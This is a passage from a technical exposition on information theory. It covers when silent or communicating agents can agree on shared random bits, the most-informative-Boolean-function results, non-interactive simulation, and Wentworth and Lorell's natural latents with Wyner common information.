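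The same function, apart from reordered and negated inputs, was already a known counterexample to a related conjecture about flipped bits, which said that simple majority gives the lowest probability of a match among all fair weighted votes. Kamath and colleagues find almost exactly where each of the two conjectures holds. For erasures and any odd n of at least 5, majority is the best function when p is below about 2/n², but not when p is between about 4/n² and 1/2. With 101 bits, some other function beats majority once more than about one bit in 2,400 survives. Below that level the second agent usually sees no bits, so the original conjecture is false in nearly every case of interest.

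However, the conjecture is false only by a small margin. The function that Kamath and colleagues use differs from majority on only two of the 2ⁿ possible strings, and for 101 bits it raises the probability of a match by less than 10⁻²⁹. They instead propose a weaker conjecture, that for p below 1/2 no function of any length beats the limit that majority approaches. Their function and the five-bit example both give some coordinates a special role, so agents without names for the coordinates would need a plan to use either.

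### What one bit can tell about a whole string

In 2013 Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar posed a version of the problem in which only the first agent reduces its string of fair bits to one bit, while the second keeps its whole noisy string. They conjectured that no one-bit summary carries more information about the noisy string than a single coordinate does, which is 0.714 bits for the noisy bit pair.

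A string can contain information that no single bit of it contains, so the 95 per cent bound on agreement does not settle this question. Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, give parity as an example. If the first agent reports whether its first two bits are equal, the report gives no information about any one of the second agent's bits, but about 0.547 bits of information about the first two of them together. Another example is the majority of three bits, which carries about 0.650 bits of information about the second agent's string, but only 0.629 bits about the second agent's own majority. Pichler, Piantanida and Matz had already proved that when both agents must reduce their strings to one bit, a single coordinate is again the most informative choice.

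Several groups independently proved the full conjecture in September 2026. Vu and Tran (2026) and Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026) coordinated the release of their papers, *Dictators are most informative* and *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*. (A dictator is a function that copies one coordinate.) Chen and colleagues checked their whole proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Mahdavifar and Beirami followed with a proof whose detailed derivations came from generative AI systems. Kramer and Saglam (2026) give the shortest proof in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, and note that OpenAI released two more in October.

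Mahdavifar and Beirami track how much information a one-bit summary carries as the noise decreases. They show that if a summary ever carried more than a single coordinate does, the difference would have to keep growing as the noise fell. But with no noise, a single coordinate carries one full bit, the most any one-bit summary can carry. The difference must then be zero or negative, so it can't have been positive at any noise level.

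Kramer and Saglam instead use induction on the length of the string. They fix one coordinate and apply the result for shorter strings to each of its two values. The difficulty is that a fair summary usually stops being fair once a coordinate is fixed. For example, if the first of three bits is 1, their majority is 1 in three cases out of four. Kramer and Saglam therefore prove a stronger bound that depends on the probability μ that the summary is 1. For the noisy bit pair, it is about

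0.81 · h(μ) − 0.096 · 4μ(1 − μ).

This equals 0.714 bits when μ is one half and is smaller otherwise. The induction also requires fixing a coordinate that does not resemble the summary too closely. The paper shows that any string of at least two bits has a coordinate that agrees with the summary between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

*Stability of the Courtade-Kumar inequality* (Vu and Tran, 2026) proves that a summary nearly as informative as a single coordinate must be nearly identical to some coordinate or its opposite. If the summary's information is ε below the maximum, the two differ on at most a fraction Cε of all strings, where C depends on the noise but not on the length of the string. C is so large that, for the noisy bit pair, the theorem constrains only summaries within roughly a ten-billionth of a bit of the maximum.

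These theorems identify the most informative kind of summary, but they don't determine which coordinate to use. If two agents without a plan each look for the bit that is most informative about the other's string, each will choose a coordinate or its opposite, but probably not the same coordinate. The rule also doesn't hold for summaries of every length, since Mahdavifar and Beirami found counterexamples for eight or more bits.

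### Three or more agents

In *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality*, Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues consider k agents who each receive a noisy copy of one hidden random string. Each agent outputs one bit, and the agents succeed only if all k bits are equal. If each copy has an error rate of about 2.6 per cent, any two agents' bits at each coordinate form the noisy bit pair.

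For three agents, copying one agreed coordinate is still best. Their three bits are either all equal or split two against one, and in a split exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The probability of a split is therefore half the sum of the three pairs' probabilities of disagreement. Each pair disagrees with a probability of at least 5 per cent, so the probability of a split is at least 7.5 per cent, which is exactly what copying achieves.

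With many agents, majority does far better. The table gives the probability that all the agents match. The majority figures are limits for very long strings, calculated from a formula in the paper by Mossel and colleagues.

| Number of agents | One agreed coordinate | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 77% | 61% |
| 100 | 7% | 41% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 28% |

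When the agents copy one coordinate, a single error spoils the match, and with 1,000 agents at least one error is almost certain. When each agent reports the majority bit of its string instead, the hidden string sometimes has a majority so large that even 1,000 agents are likely to all report it correctly. Mossel and colleagues prove that, whatever the strategy, the probability of success still falls to zero as the number of agents, k, grows. But it can fall as slowly as a small power of k, here roughly k to the power −1/9, and majority achieves this rate. The best strategy known for a large group does not use names for the coordinates, so the group loses little by not having them.

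The best strategy also depends on how the agents' data are related. If the agents form a chain, with each receiving a noisy copy of the previous agent's string, copying one agreed coordinate is best for any number of agents. Other networks combine a chain with a large group of agents around one hidden string. Mossel and colleagues show that in some of these networks, the agents in the group should take a majority vote while those in the chain copy a single coordinate.

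## How much more can they agree on, and what does communication add?

A latent such as a diagnosis has many possible values, so the agents must agree on more than one bit. Suppose each agent outputs a string of k fair bits, and the agents succeed only if all k bits match. With the noisy bit pair, if each agent copies the first k bits it sees, they succeed with probability 0.95^k, which is about 60 per cent for 10 bits and 0.6 per cent for 100.

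When the agents copy 100 bits, about five don't match in a typical round, and a single mismatch means the full strings differ. No strategy can lower the average number of mismatches, because no single output bit can match more than 95 per cent of the time. But another strategy might concentrate the mismatches in fewer rounds. If they all fell in the same rounds, the agents could match on all 100 bits 95 per cent of the time.

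Bogdanov and Mossel, in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, proved that this is impossible. If each bit flips with probability ε, the probability of matching on k bits is below 2^(−kε/(1−ε)). For the noisy bit pair, ε is 0.05 and the limit is 2^(−k/19), which halves with every 19 extra bits, while the success rate of copying halves about every 13.5. By copying, the agents can match on 13 bits at better than even odds, but no strategy can do that for 19 bits, even if each agent has a million bits.

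The proof uses the set of strings that lead to each output, which has probability 2^(−k). If both agents use the same function, they match when the noisy copy of a string stays in the same set as the original. By the small-set expansion theorem, this happens with probability at most a^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) for a set of probability a. The exponent is 1/19 when ρ = 0.9. Using two different functions does not help, because they match with probability at most the geometric mean of the rates at which each function would match itself.

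### Choosing the nearest centre

Bogdanov and Mossel also found a strategy that beats copying when k is large. The agents agree beforehand on a numbered list of 2^k strings, called centres, each much longer than k bits. Each agent then finds the centre that differs from its own string in the fewest places and outputs that centre's number. To make all outputs equally likely, the agents construct the centres from one random string and k random sets of positions. They make each centre by flipping the string's bits in a different combination of these sets.

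With only two centres, this amounts to a majority vote over the places where the centres differ, which is worse than copying one bit. With very many centres, it is better than copying bits, because the strings closest to a given centre form roughly a ball, and noise moves a string out of a very small ball less often than it changes one of the string's first k bits.

For the noisy bit pair, the theorem applies for 48 bits or more. It guarantees a success rate of at least 0.003/√(kε) times the upper limit.

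| Bits | Copying | Nearest centre, guaranteed | Limit for any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻² |
| 500 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² | 7.2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 5.3 × 10⁻²³ | 6.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The guaranteed success rate exceeds that of copying only above about 500 bits. At 1,000 bits it is more than a thousand times higher, though both rates are negligible. At 100 bits, we can't tell from the theorem which strategy is better. (The summary of this result in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* omits the factor of 0.003. Without that factor, the formula would give 0.8 per cent at 100 bits, slightly more than copying.) The true success rate must be higher than the guarantee, because the proof counts only matches in which both strings fall in a small ball around one centre, and these balls cover at most a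 quarter of all strings.

Errors come in bunches when each draw is a symbol with many possible values. Chan, Mossel and Neeman consider a source in which the second agent's symbol is a copy of the first agent's with probability 1 − ε and a fresh random symbol otherwise. With two possible symbols and ε = 0.1, this is the noisy bit pair, since half of the fresh bits match by chance. With 1,024 possible symbols, each symbol carries 10 bits, so the agents can output 100 bits by copying 10 symbols. Their outputs then match about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when they copy 100 noisy bits.

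Chan, Mossel and Neeman proved that on large alphabets no strategy does much better than copying, and that the ball construction does much worse. The ball construction's success rate falls by at least a fixed factor for each bit of output, while copying's falls by a fixed factor for each symbol, however many bits the symbol carries.

### Which pairs of outputs can silent agents produce?

The agents may want something other than a match, such as outputs that are usually opposite or that match more often on some values than on others. Non-interactive simulation is the general problem of determining which joint distributions of outputs two agents can produce from a given source without communicating, using as many draws as they like. They only need to come arbitrarily close to the target distribution in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that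 two distributions assign to the same event.

Finding how often the agents can agree is hard even for very simple sources. In *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions*, Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan discuss a source in which the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely. Its maximal correlation is 1/2, so two fair output bits can match at most 75 per cent of the time. With one draw and private coin flips, the agents can reach 62.5 per cent. With many draws, Witsenhausen's strategy of adding them up reaches 66.7 per cent. Before 2016, no method was known for deciding whether the agents could reach, say, 74.5 per cent.

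A computer that tried every pair of functions of one draw, then of two draws, and so on, would have no rule for when to stop. Suppose one draw in a million comes from a special part of the source where both agents see the same fair bit, and the other draws are nearly useless. Each agent can tell the two kinds of draw apart. The agents can do almost nothing with a thousand draws, but with several million they can both report the bit from the first special draw, and they will nearly always match.

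Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan solved this problem for outputs of one bit each by calculating a number of draws beyond which more barely help. Their algorithm either finds functions that come within a chosen distance δ of the target or establishes that no functions come within a fixed multiple of δ. The proof simplifies any strategy until only a limited number of draws matter individually. The rest matter only through sums that behave like Gaussian variables, for which a theorem by Borell gives the exact range of possible match rates. The algorithm could in principle settle the 74.5 per cent question, but its running time is doubly exponential and they did not run it on that case.

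De, Mossel and Neeman (2017), in *Non interactive simulation of correlated distributions is decidable*, extended the result to outputs with any finite number of values. Even three values cause two difficulties that two values do not. First, Borell's theorem had no known counterpart for three values, even when all three are equally likely. Second, the agents' separate probabilities and their match rate no longer determine the whole joint distribution, because they fix only five of the eight free entries in a three-by-three table. De and colleagues showed that simple functions of a limited number of Gaussian variables can approximate the whole table produced by any strategy. However, their bound on the number of draws grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

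The bound has since come down a long way. Ghazi, Kamath and Raghavendra (2017), in *Dimension Reduction for Polynomials over Gaussian Space and Applications*, reduced it to a single exponential. They replace a long list of Gaussian variables with random combinations of a much shorter list. Both agents use the same random combinations, so each can convert its own function without knowing the other's. More recently, Wang (2026), in *Polynomial Sample Complexity of Noninteractive Simulation over Finite Alphabets*, proved a polynomial bound. If the agents' outputs have a and b possible values and the permitted error is δ, the number of draws needed is at most

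C · (ab/δ)^A,

where C and A depend only on the source.

The bound is polynomial but can still be very large. For one-bit outputs from a particular source with maximal correlation 7/15, Wang calculates an exponent of just under 19, so halving the error multiplies the bound by roughly half a million. Wang notes that this exponent comes from the proof method and has no matching lower bound. The bound is also polynomial in the number of possible outputs, which is 2^100 for 100-bit strings.

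A more basic limitation is that the theorem holds for one fixed source at a time. Its constants may grow without limit as the maximal correlation approaches 1 or as one of the source's values becomes very rare. No proof could remove this dependence entirely, because in the example with special draws, the agents need about a million draws if one draw in a million is special and about a billion if one in a billion is. All of this work also assumes that the agents know the source's exact probabilities. Agents who had to estimate them from data could easily miss the rare draws their agreement depends on.

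### Sending a message

Now suppose the first agent can send a message. It sees 101, and the second agent sees 100. The first agent reports that its first two bits differ from each other, and so do its last two. Only 101 and 010 fit this report, and 101 is closer to 100, so the second agent correctly chooses 101. This works whenever the agents' strings differ in at most one place.

The message in this example uses two bits to get three bits of agreement, but longer strings need fewer message bits per bit of agreement. Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues describe the general method in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2015). The first agent chooses random sets of positions and reports whether the number of 1s in each set is odd or even. If the string has k bits, about 2^(0.286k) strings differ from the second agent's in roughly 5 per cent of places. Each report rules out about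 half of the wrong strings, so slightly more than 0.286k reports leave only the right one. With a million bits, about 290,000 reports are enough for almost certain agreement on the whole string. The 0.286 is the conditional entropy H(X | Y), and no method can recover the whole string from fewer bits per position, a bound called the Slepian–Wolf limit.

The conversation must grow in proportion to k, even though the agents do not have to agree on the first agent's exact string. Canonne and colleagues prove this by turning a short conversation into a protocol without communication. Suppose a conversation of c bits lets the agents agree on k bits with probability γ. Without communication, each agent can invent data for the other that fit its own view, simulate both sides of the conversation and output the result. There are at most 2^c possible conversations. If they were all equally likely, each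 agent would reproduce the real one with probability 2^(−c), and both would do so with probability 4^(−c). When both did, their outputs would match whenever the original protocol succeeds.

Some conversations are more likely than others, and accounting for this lowers the probability of a match to (γ³/32) · 4^(−c). Silent agents cannot match on k bits with probability above 2^(−k/19), so c must be at least about k/38 when γ is close to 1. For agreement on a million bits, this lower bound is 26,000 bits of communication, less than a tenth of what the method above uses.

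### The price of an agreed bit

In 1998, Ahlswede and Csiszár found the exact trade-off for agents who use many draws and want to agree almost certainly. In the version with a single message, which Sudan and colleagues explain in their survey, the first agent forms a description U of its view X, and the two agents agree on U. For each draw,

bits agreed = I(U;X),
bits sent = I(U;X | Y).

The agents prepare a long list of possible descriptions and sort it into bins. The first agent finds a description that fits its string and sends only the bin number. The second agent then picks the description in that bin that fits its own string.

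For the noisy bit pair, U can be a copy of X with deliberate errors. The table shows how much communication is needed at error rates of 0, 10 and 25 per cent, and as the rate approaches 50 per cent.

| Errors added | Bits agreed per draw | Bits sent per draw | Bits sent per agreed bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.115 | 0.217 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.037 | 0.197 |
| near 50% | near 0 | near 0 | 0.19 |

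A rougher description uses more draws but makes each agreed bit cheaper. The price approaches 1 − ρ², or 0.19, and cannot go lower.

The difference between bits agreed and bits sent is I(U;Y), which is never more than the mutual information of 0.714 bits per draw. The first row reaches this maximum. Beyond that point, each extra bit sent adds only one agreed bit. Mutual information is therefore the largest surplus of agreed bits over sent bits, and agents cannot get this surplus without communicating. With a million draws of the noisy bit pair, agents who send about 286,000 bits can agree on about 714,000 more bits than they sent. They can turn this surplus into a secret key, and an eavesdropper who hears the message learns almost nothing about the key.

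Guruswami and Radhakrishnan later connected this result with the limit for silent agents. They allow a single message and unlimited draws, and ask how long the message must be if the agents need to agree on k bits only with probability 2^(−θk). As Sudan and colleagues state the result, the answer for the noisy bit pair, apart from lower-order terms, is

((1 − ρ²)(1 − θ) − 2ρ√((1 − ρ²)θ)) · k.

For 1,000 bits, near-certain agreement requires about 190 bits of communication, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreement requires about 110. The required communication falls to zero at θ = 1/19, which is exactly Bogdanov and Mossel's limit.

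### Using noisy bits directly

Agents do not always need to agree on random bits before using them. Canonne and colleagues consider a sender and a receiver with somewhat different beliefs about which messages are likely. The agents treat their noisy random strings as two copies of a dictionary that assigns a random word to each possible message. About 5 per cent of the letters differ between the copies. The sender transmits its word for the message, using a longer word if the message is unlikely. The receiver finds the messages with similar words in its own copy and chooses the one it considers most likely.

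If the sender's and receiver's probabilities for each message differ by at most a factor of 2^Δ, the average transmission length is about 1.4 times (H + 2Δ) bits, plus a constant, where H is the entropy of the message under the sender's beliefs. The factor of 1.4 is 1/0.714 and compensates for the misprints. The length does not depend on how many messages are possible, but it would if the agents first communicated to obtain a perfectly shared dictionary.

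### When replies help

For the noisy bit pair, replies from the second agent do not reduce the communication needed for near-certain agreement. For some other sources they reduce it enormously, as *Communication-Rounds Tradeoffs for Common Randomness and Secret Key Generation* (Bafna, Ghazi and colleagues, 2018) shows. In the paper's source, each agent has a numbered list of n random strings. The lists are unrelated except at one number, where they contain the same string. To find that number, the agents have to follow a trail of r steps, each leading from one number to the next. The second agent knows the starting number and the even steps, and the first agent knows the odd steps.

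If the agents take turns reporting where the trail has led, they need r + 1 short messages. With a million strings and ten steps, they send eleven messages of 20 bits each, or 220 bits in total. The string they then share can be any length. Bafna and colleagues proved that with slightly fewer than half as many rounds, agreeing on a long string requires almost n bits of communication, up to logarithmic factors. The agents' copies of the shared string already match, so they communicate only to find out which string it is.

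## When is one agent's latent guaranteed to be a function of the other's?

So far, each agent has had its own view and has tried to match the other's output. In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, Alice and Bob both model the same two observables, X1 and X2, and neither tries to match the other's output. Alice can't inspect Bob's model, so she needs a property of her own latent that guarantees it is a function of his, whichever latent he uses.

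The two agents must make the same predictions about X1 and X2, though they may disagree about other observables. Alice's latent must also be a mediator in her model, as Bob's is in his. This requirement is reasonable, since people usually add latents to a model to explain why the observables are related.

### Mediators and redundant variables

A mediator M can be exact or approximate. Its mediation error, I(X1;X2 | M), is the average number of bits that one observable still reveals about the other to someone who knows M. An exact mediator has an error of zero.

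A variable R is redundant if each observable determines it by itself, so that R = f(X1) = g(X2). Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which any small patch of the bicycle reveals. The redundancy errors H(R | X1) and H(R | X2) are the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only X1 or only X2.

Mediators tend to contain a lot of information, while redundant variables tend to contain little. For example, X1 is a mediator, even though it includes every detail unrelated to X2, and a constant is a redundant variable. A natural latent has to be both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas in equilibrium, where X1 and X2 are the exact states of two well-separated regions. Each region contains so many molecules that the temperature can be determined very precisely from either one. Given the temperature, the molecules in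 one region don't help predict those in the other. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redundant variable, R is a function of M.

Suppose M has some particular value. X1 and X2 are then independent, so f(X1) and g(X2) are too. But both are equal to R, so R is independent of itself. Let p be the probability that R has some value r. The probability that f(X1) and g(X2) both equal r is p, because they are the same variable, and it is also p · p, because they are independent. So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M, so M determines R.

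The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of which variables depend on which. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses only entropies, and an argument of that kind takes two lines.

H(R | M) = I(R;X1 | M) + H(R | M, X1)
≤ I(X1;X2 | M) + H(R | X2) + H(R | X1)

The first line splits the uncertainty about R given M into the part that X1 would resolve and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(R | X1). The resolved part is at most the information X1 gives about X2 once M is known, plus the uncertainty about R given X2. The uncertainty about R given M is therefore at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

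Alice's and Bob's latents belong to different models, but one probability distribution can cover both if Alice's latent is exactly redundant. Her latent is then a function of X1, which Bob's model contains, so he can compute it there. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that the same proof works almost unchanged without a joint distribution over everybody's latents if it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in one particular string by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

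If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so hers is a function of his. A natural latent is in this sense the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable because, as a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each is a function of the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling. The common part is the largest redundant variable, so it is the same as the exact natural latent when one exists, as with the block in the two-block table.

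### Why no other latent will do

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, which is that Alice has the guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob is free to use X1 itself as his latent. For someone who knows X1, it is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so X1 is a legitimate mediator. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X1. Bob could equally well use X2, so it must be a function of X2 as well. Her latent is then redundant, and she already assumed that it was a mediator. (She does need that assumption, because a constant is a function of every latent Bob could have.)

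The converse depends on Bob choosing a rather odd latent. If X1 and X2 are pictures from two cameras and Bob uses X1 as his latent, he treats the second picture as a noisy consequence of the first, with no scene behind either. Wentworth and Lorell describe their conditions as the most general ones in the absence of further constraints, and a constraint on Bob might well change the answer. For example, Alice might be able to guarantee more if she knew that Bob preferred simple latents. In the noisy bit pair, however, one agent can explain the pair with the hidden bit W and another with X, and neither latent is a function of the other even though both are ordinary choices.

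### What if the agents divide the data differently?

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split the data into X1 and X2. Suppose the data are four bits, where the first two are copies of one fair bit and the last two are copies of another. Alice puts the first and third bits in X1 and the second and fourth in X2. Each half then contains both fair bits, and her natural latent is the pair of them, with an entropy of 2 bits. Bob puts the first two bits in X1 and the last two in X2. His halves are independent, so a constant is a valid mediator for him. The two agents make identical predictions about all four bits, but Bob's constant latent gives no information about Alice's.

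Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption and call it crucial. They usually picture X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, a division that different agents might plausibly share. They also suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those, although they concede that matching words to parts is still hard.

For some latents, it hardly matters how the data is divided. Almost any way of dividing a gas into two large regions leaves enough molecules in each to reveal the temperature. The division matters in the four-bit example because each fair bit has only two copies, and Bob happened to put both on the same side. So we should expect the guarantee to be most useful for latents that can be recovered from many different parts of the data.

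### What if their predictions differ slightly?

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that the guarantee can fail badly when the two agree only approximately.

In their counterexample, X1 is a message of a million random bits sent into a channel, and X2 is what comes out. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each assigns the other's belief a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The message is very nearly a perfect natural latent for Alice, but for Bob a constant is very nearly perfect, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit, so their latents differ by a million bits.

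Wentworth and Lorell measure the distance between the two agents' predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that an observation gives for one distribution over another when the first is correct. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. But it seems generous to say that Alice and Bob nearly agree, because after seeing the input, Alice would be almost certain of the output and Bob would have no idea what it was. They could find out which of them was right by using the channel once. Both latents can be nearly natural in this example only if the agents' predictions are at least several bits apart, so the example doesn't cover agents whose predictions differ by a small fraction of a bit.

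Wentworth and Lorell consider a similar reply, that a small divergence is the wrong test of whether two distributions are close. They are reluctant to give up this test because they want their theory to connect with information theory and thermodynamics. A second remedy is to require a particular natural latent, constructed by redrawing each observable at random given the others. Alice and Bob then still disagree about how likely the values of their latents are, but they differ by only about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this construction, but it gets worse as the number of observables grows, and they call it mediocre. Their third suggestion is to assume that there is one true distribution and ask for latents that are natural under it.

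A commenter on the post questions whether there is anything to fix, since a short paper that decides between two competing theories of the brain should greatly change the concepts of researchers who read it, even though it contains few bits. This seems right, but Alice still has no guarantee if she and Bob have read different papers, and she can't tell from the theorem how much their predictions can differ before it fails. Whether separately trained networks make close enough predictions is an empirical question.

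### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X1) and records the median (R), which is whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times (X2).

The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines R exactly. The second batch has a different median only about 2 per cent of the time, almost always when the bias is close to one half, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that H(R | X2) is about 0.058 bits. Their version of the theorem adds the mediation error to twice the larger redundancy error, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave the tighter bound of 0.058 bits as an exercise. It follows from the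 two-line inequality above because H(R | X1) is zero. The actual uncertainty about R given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the 0.058-bit bound is fairly tight.

More flips help the two agents agree because all 2,000 of Carol's flips have the same cause, which each batch measures a thousand times. With one flip in each batch, the two results have a correlation of only 1/3. With n flips in each, the two counts of heads have a correlation of n/(n + 2), or 0.998 for 1,000 flips. With a million flips in each batch, the redundancy error of the median falls to about 0.002 bits. This is consistent with the theorem of Gács and Körner, by which more data never helps two agents agree, because that theorem is about independent draws. In a million draws of the noisy bit pair, each pair has its own hidden cause, and learning about one cause doesn't help with the next.

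Gács and Körner's theorem still applies if we treat the pair of batches as a single draw. Any number of heads in the first batch can occur with any number in the second, so the batches have no common part, and the medians are never certain to match. Carol could make the disagreements disappear only by flipping the same coin more times, not by repeating the experiment with a thousand different coins.

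### Wyner common information

Exact natural latents are rare because few pairs of observables have a common part, and even fewer have one that explains all of their dependence. When a pair has no natural latent, it helps to know how large a mediator has to be.

In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined what is now called the Wyner common information of X1 and X2. It is the smallest possible value of I(X1,X2;M) over all exact mediators M, which is the least information a mediator can carry about the two observables together. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) describes one practical meaning of it. Two machines that can't communicate have to generate many independent copies of the pair (X1, X2), with one machine producing X1 and the other X2, starting from a shared string of random bits. The Wyner common information is the number of shared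 bits they need per copy.

For the noisy bit pair, the best mediator is the hidden fair bit W. Each agent's bit is a copy of W with an error rate of about 2.6 per cent. The two bits together have an entropy of 1.286 bits. Given W, they are independent, and each has an entropy of h(0.026), or about 0.172 bits. So W carries 1.286 − 2 · 0.172 ≈ 0.942 bits of information about the pair. The three measures for the pair are therefore as follows.

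| Measure | Noisy bit pair |
|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.714 bits |
| Wyner common information | 0.942 bits |

The three quantities always come in this order. Mutual information is at most the Wyner common information because all the information X1 contains about X2 has to pass through the mediator M, so I(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;M) ≤ I(X1,X2;M). A mediator that completely explains the correlation between X1 and X2 usually needs more bits than their mutual information.

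The Gács–Körner common information, the mutual information and the Wyner common information are all equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists. A natural latent N is a mediator, so the Wyner common information is at most H(N). N is also redundant, so the Gács–Körner common information is at least H(N). Since the Gács–Körner common information is never more than the mutual information, which is never more than the Wyner common information, all three are equal. Conversely, if the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information, the common part is a mediator and hence a natural latent.

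Checking for an exact natural latent only requires finding the connected components of the table and testing whether the observables are independent within each. Computing the Wyner common information is much harder. Bruno and Vaccaro proved that it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large table unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses the fact that each value of a mediator corresponds to a rectangle of the table, meaning a set of rows and a set of columns in which every pairing can occur. The tables in the proof have n rows, each with d positive cells, and all positive cells have the same probability. X1 is always a mediator for such a table, and it carries log₂ n bits. If no rectangle of positive cells has more than d cells, no mediator carries fewer bits. If a larger rectangle exists, there is a mediator that carries slightly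 fewer. Computing the Wyner common information precisely would therefore determine whether a table contains a larger rectangle, a problem known to be NP-hard. Replacing the zeros in the table with very small probabilities does not make the problem easier.

Bruno and Vaccaro's hardness result rules out fast algorithms only when the error must be below 1/(8N²), where N is the number of positive cells. For a table with 100 positive cells, that is about 0.00001 bits. A rough estimate may still be easy to compute, and it would be enough for Alice to check whether she was close to a natural latent.

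### The price of an approximate natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist and say the interesting ones are usually approximate. We can work out how good the approximation can be.

This requires a weaker definition of redundancy, which allows the latent to contain some noise of its own. Suppose that V is the temperature of a gas together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. No region of the gas reveals the coin toss, so H(V | X1) is at least 1 bit. The weaker definition instead uses the errors I(V;X2 | X1) and I(V;X1 | X2), which measure how much information one observable adds about V once the other is known. The coin toss doesn't contribute to these errors, because it is unrelated to both regions. A latent with small errors under this definition is a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the original definition is a deterministic natural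 latent. The stochastic errors are never larger than the deterministic ones.

For any latent and any two observables, the definitions of mutual information give

I(V;X1 | X2) + I(V;X2 | X1) = I(X1,X2;V) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2 | V).

The total redundancy error is the information that V carries about the data, minus the mutual information, plus the mediation error. If V is an exact mediator, the last term is zero and the first is at least the Wyner common information, so the total redundancy error is at least the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. For the noisy bit pair, this lower bound is 0.942 − 0.714 = 0.228 bits.

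For two thermometers whose readings jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the Wyner common information exceeds the mutual information by log₂(1 + ρ) bits. At ρ = 0.9, the mutual information is about 1.20 bits and the Wyner common information about 2.12, so the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of 0.46 bits for each thermometer. Better thermometers increase this error, which rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1. When the readings are identical, the error is zero because the reading itself is a natural latent.

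Alice can do better by leaving some of the dependence unexplained. At ρ = 0.9, allowing a mediation error of 0.1 bits lets her cut each redundancy error from 0.46 to 0.24 bits. The information theorists Sula and Gastpar found the smallest possible mediator for each level of mediation error, and we can calculate the best compromise from their formula. Whatever variable Alice chooses for the two noisy thermometers, the largest of the three errors is at least 0.18 bits at ρ = 0.9, and this minimum rises to about 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

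The half-bit also appears in Carol's experiment. For someone who has seen the first batch, the second doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias. Halving the variance of a bell curve reduces its entropy by half a bit, however narrow the curve was. So the second batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias, whether the batches contain a thousand flips or a billion.

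A similar coin example in *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) suggests that the exact bias is only a stochastic natural latent, but that its first binary digit, which roughly indicates whether the bias is above or below one half, is a deterministic one. The digit is nearly redundant but a poor mediator. Carol's two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The table compares it with two alternatives. The first two latents are functions of the first batch, so they have a redundancy error only for the second batch.

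| Latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether heads or tails is more common | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the share of heads | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bit |
| The bias itself | 0.5 bits for each batch | 0 bits |

Finer categories explain more of the dependence but create more boundaries at which the batches can disagree. None of these latents is natural to within a small fraction of a bit. Two blocks of 500 die rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, so Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent over the blocks. However, the error in bits does not shrink with more rolls. It becomes small only relative to the mutual information, which keeps growing. The guarantee for the median still holds because the theorem requires only that Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. Alice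 can expect Bob's latent to determine which side of the coin is favoured, even though the two batches have much more than this in common.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

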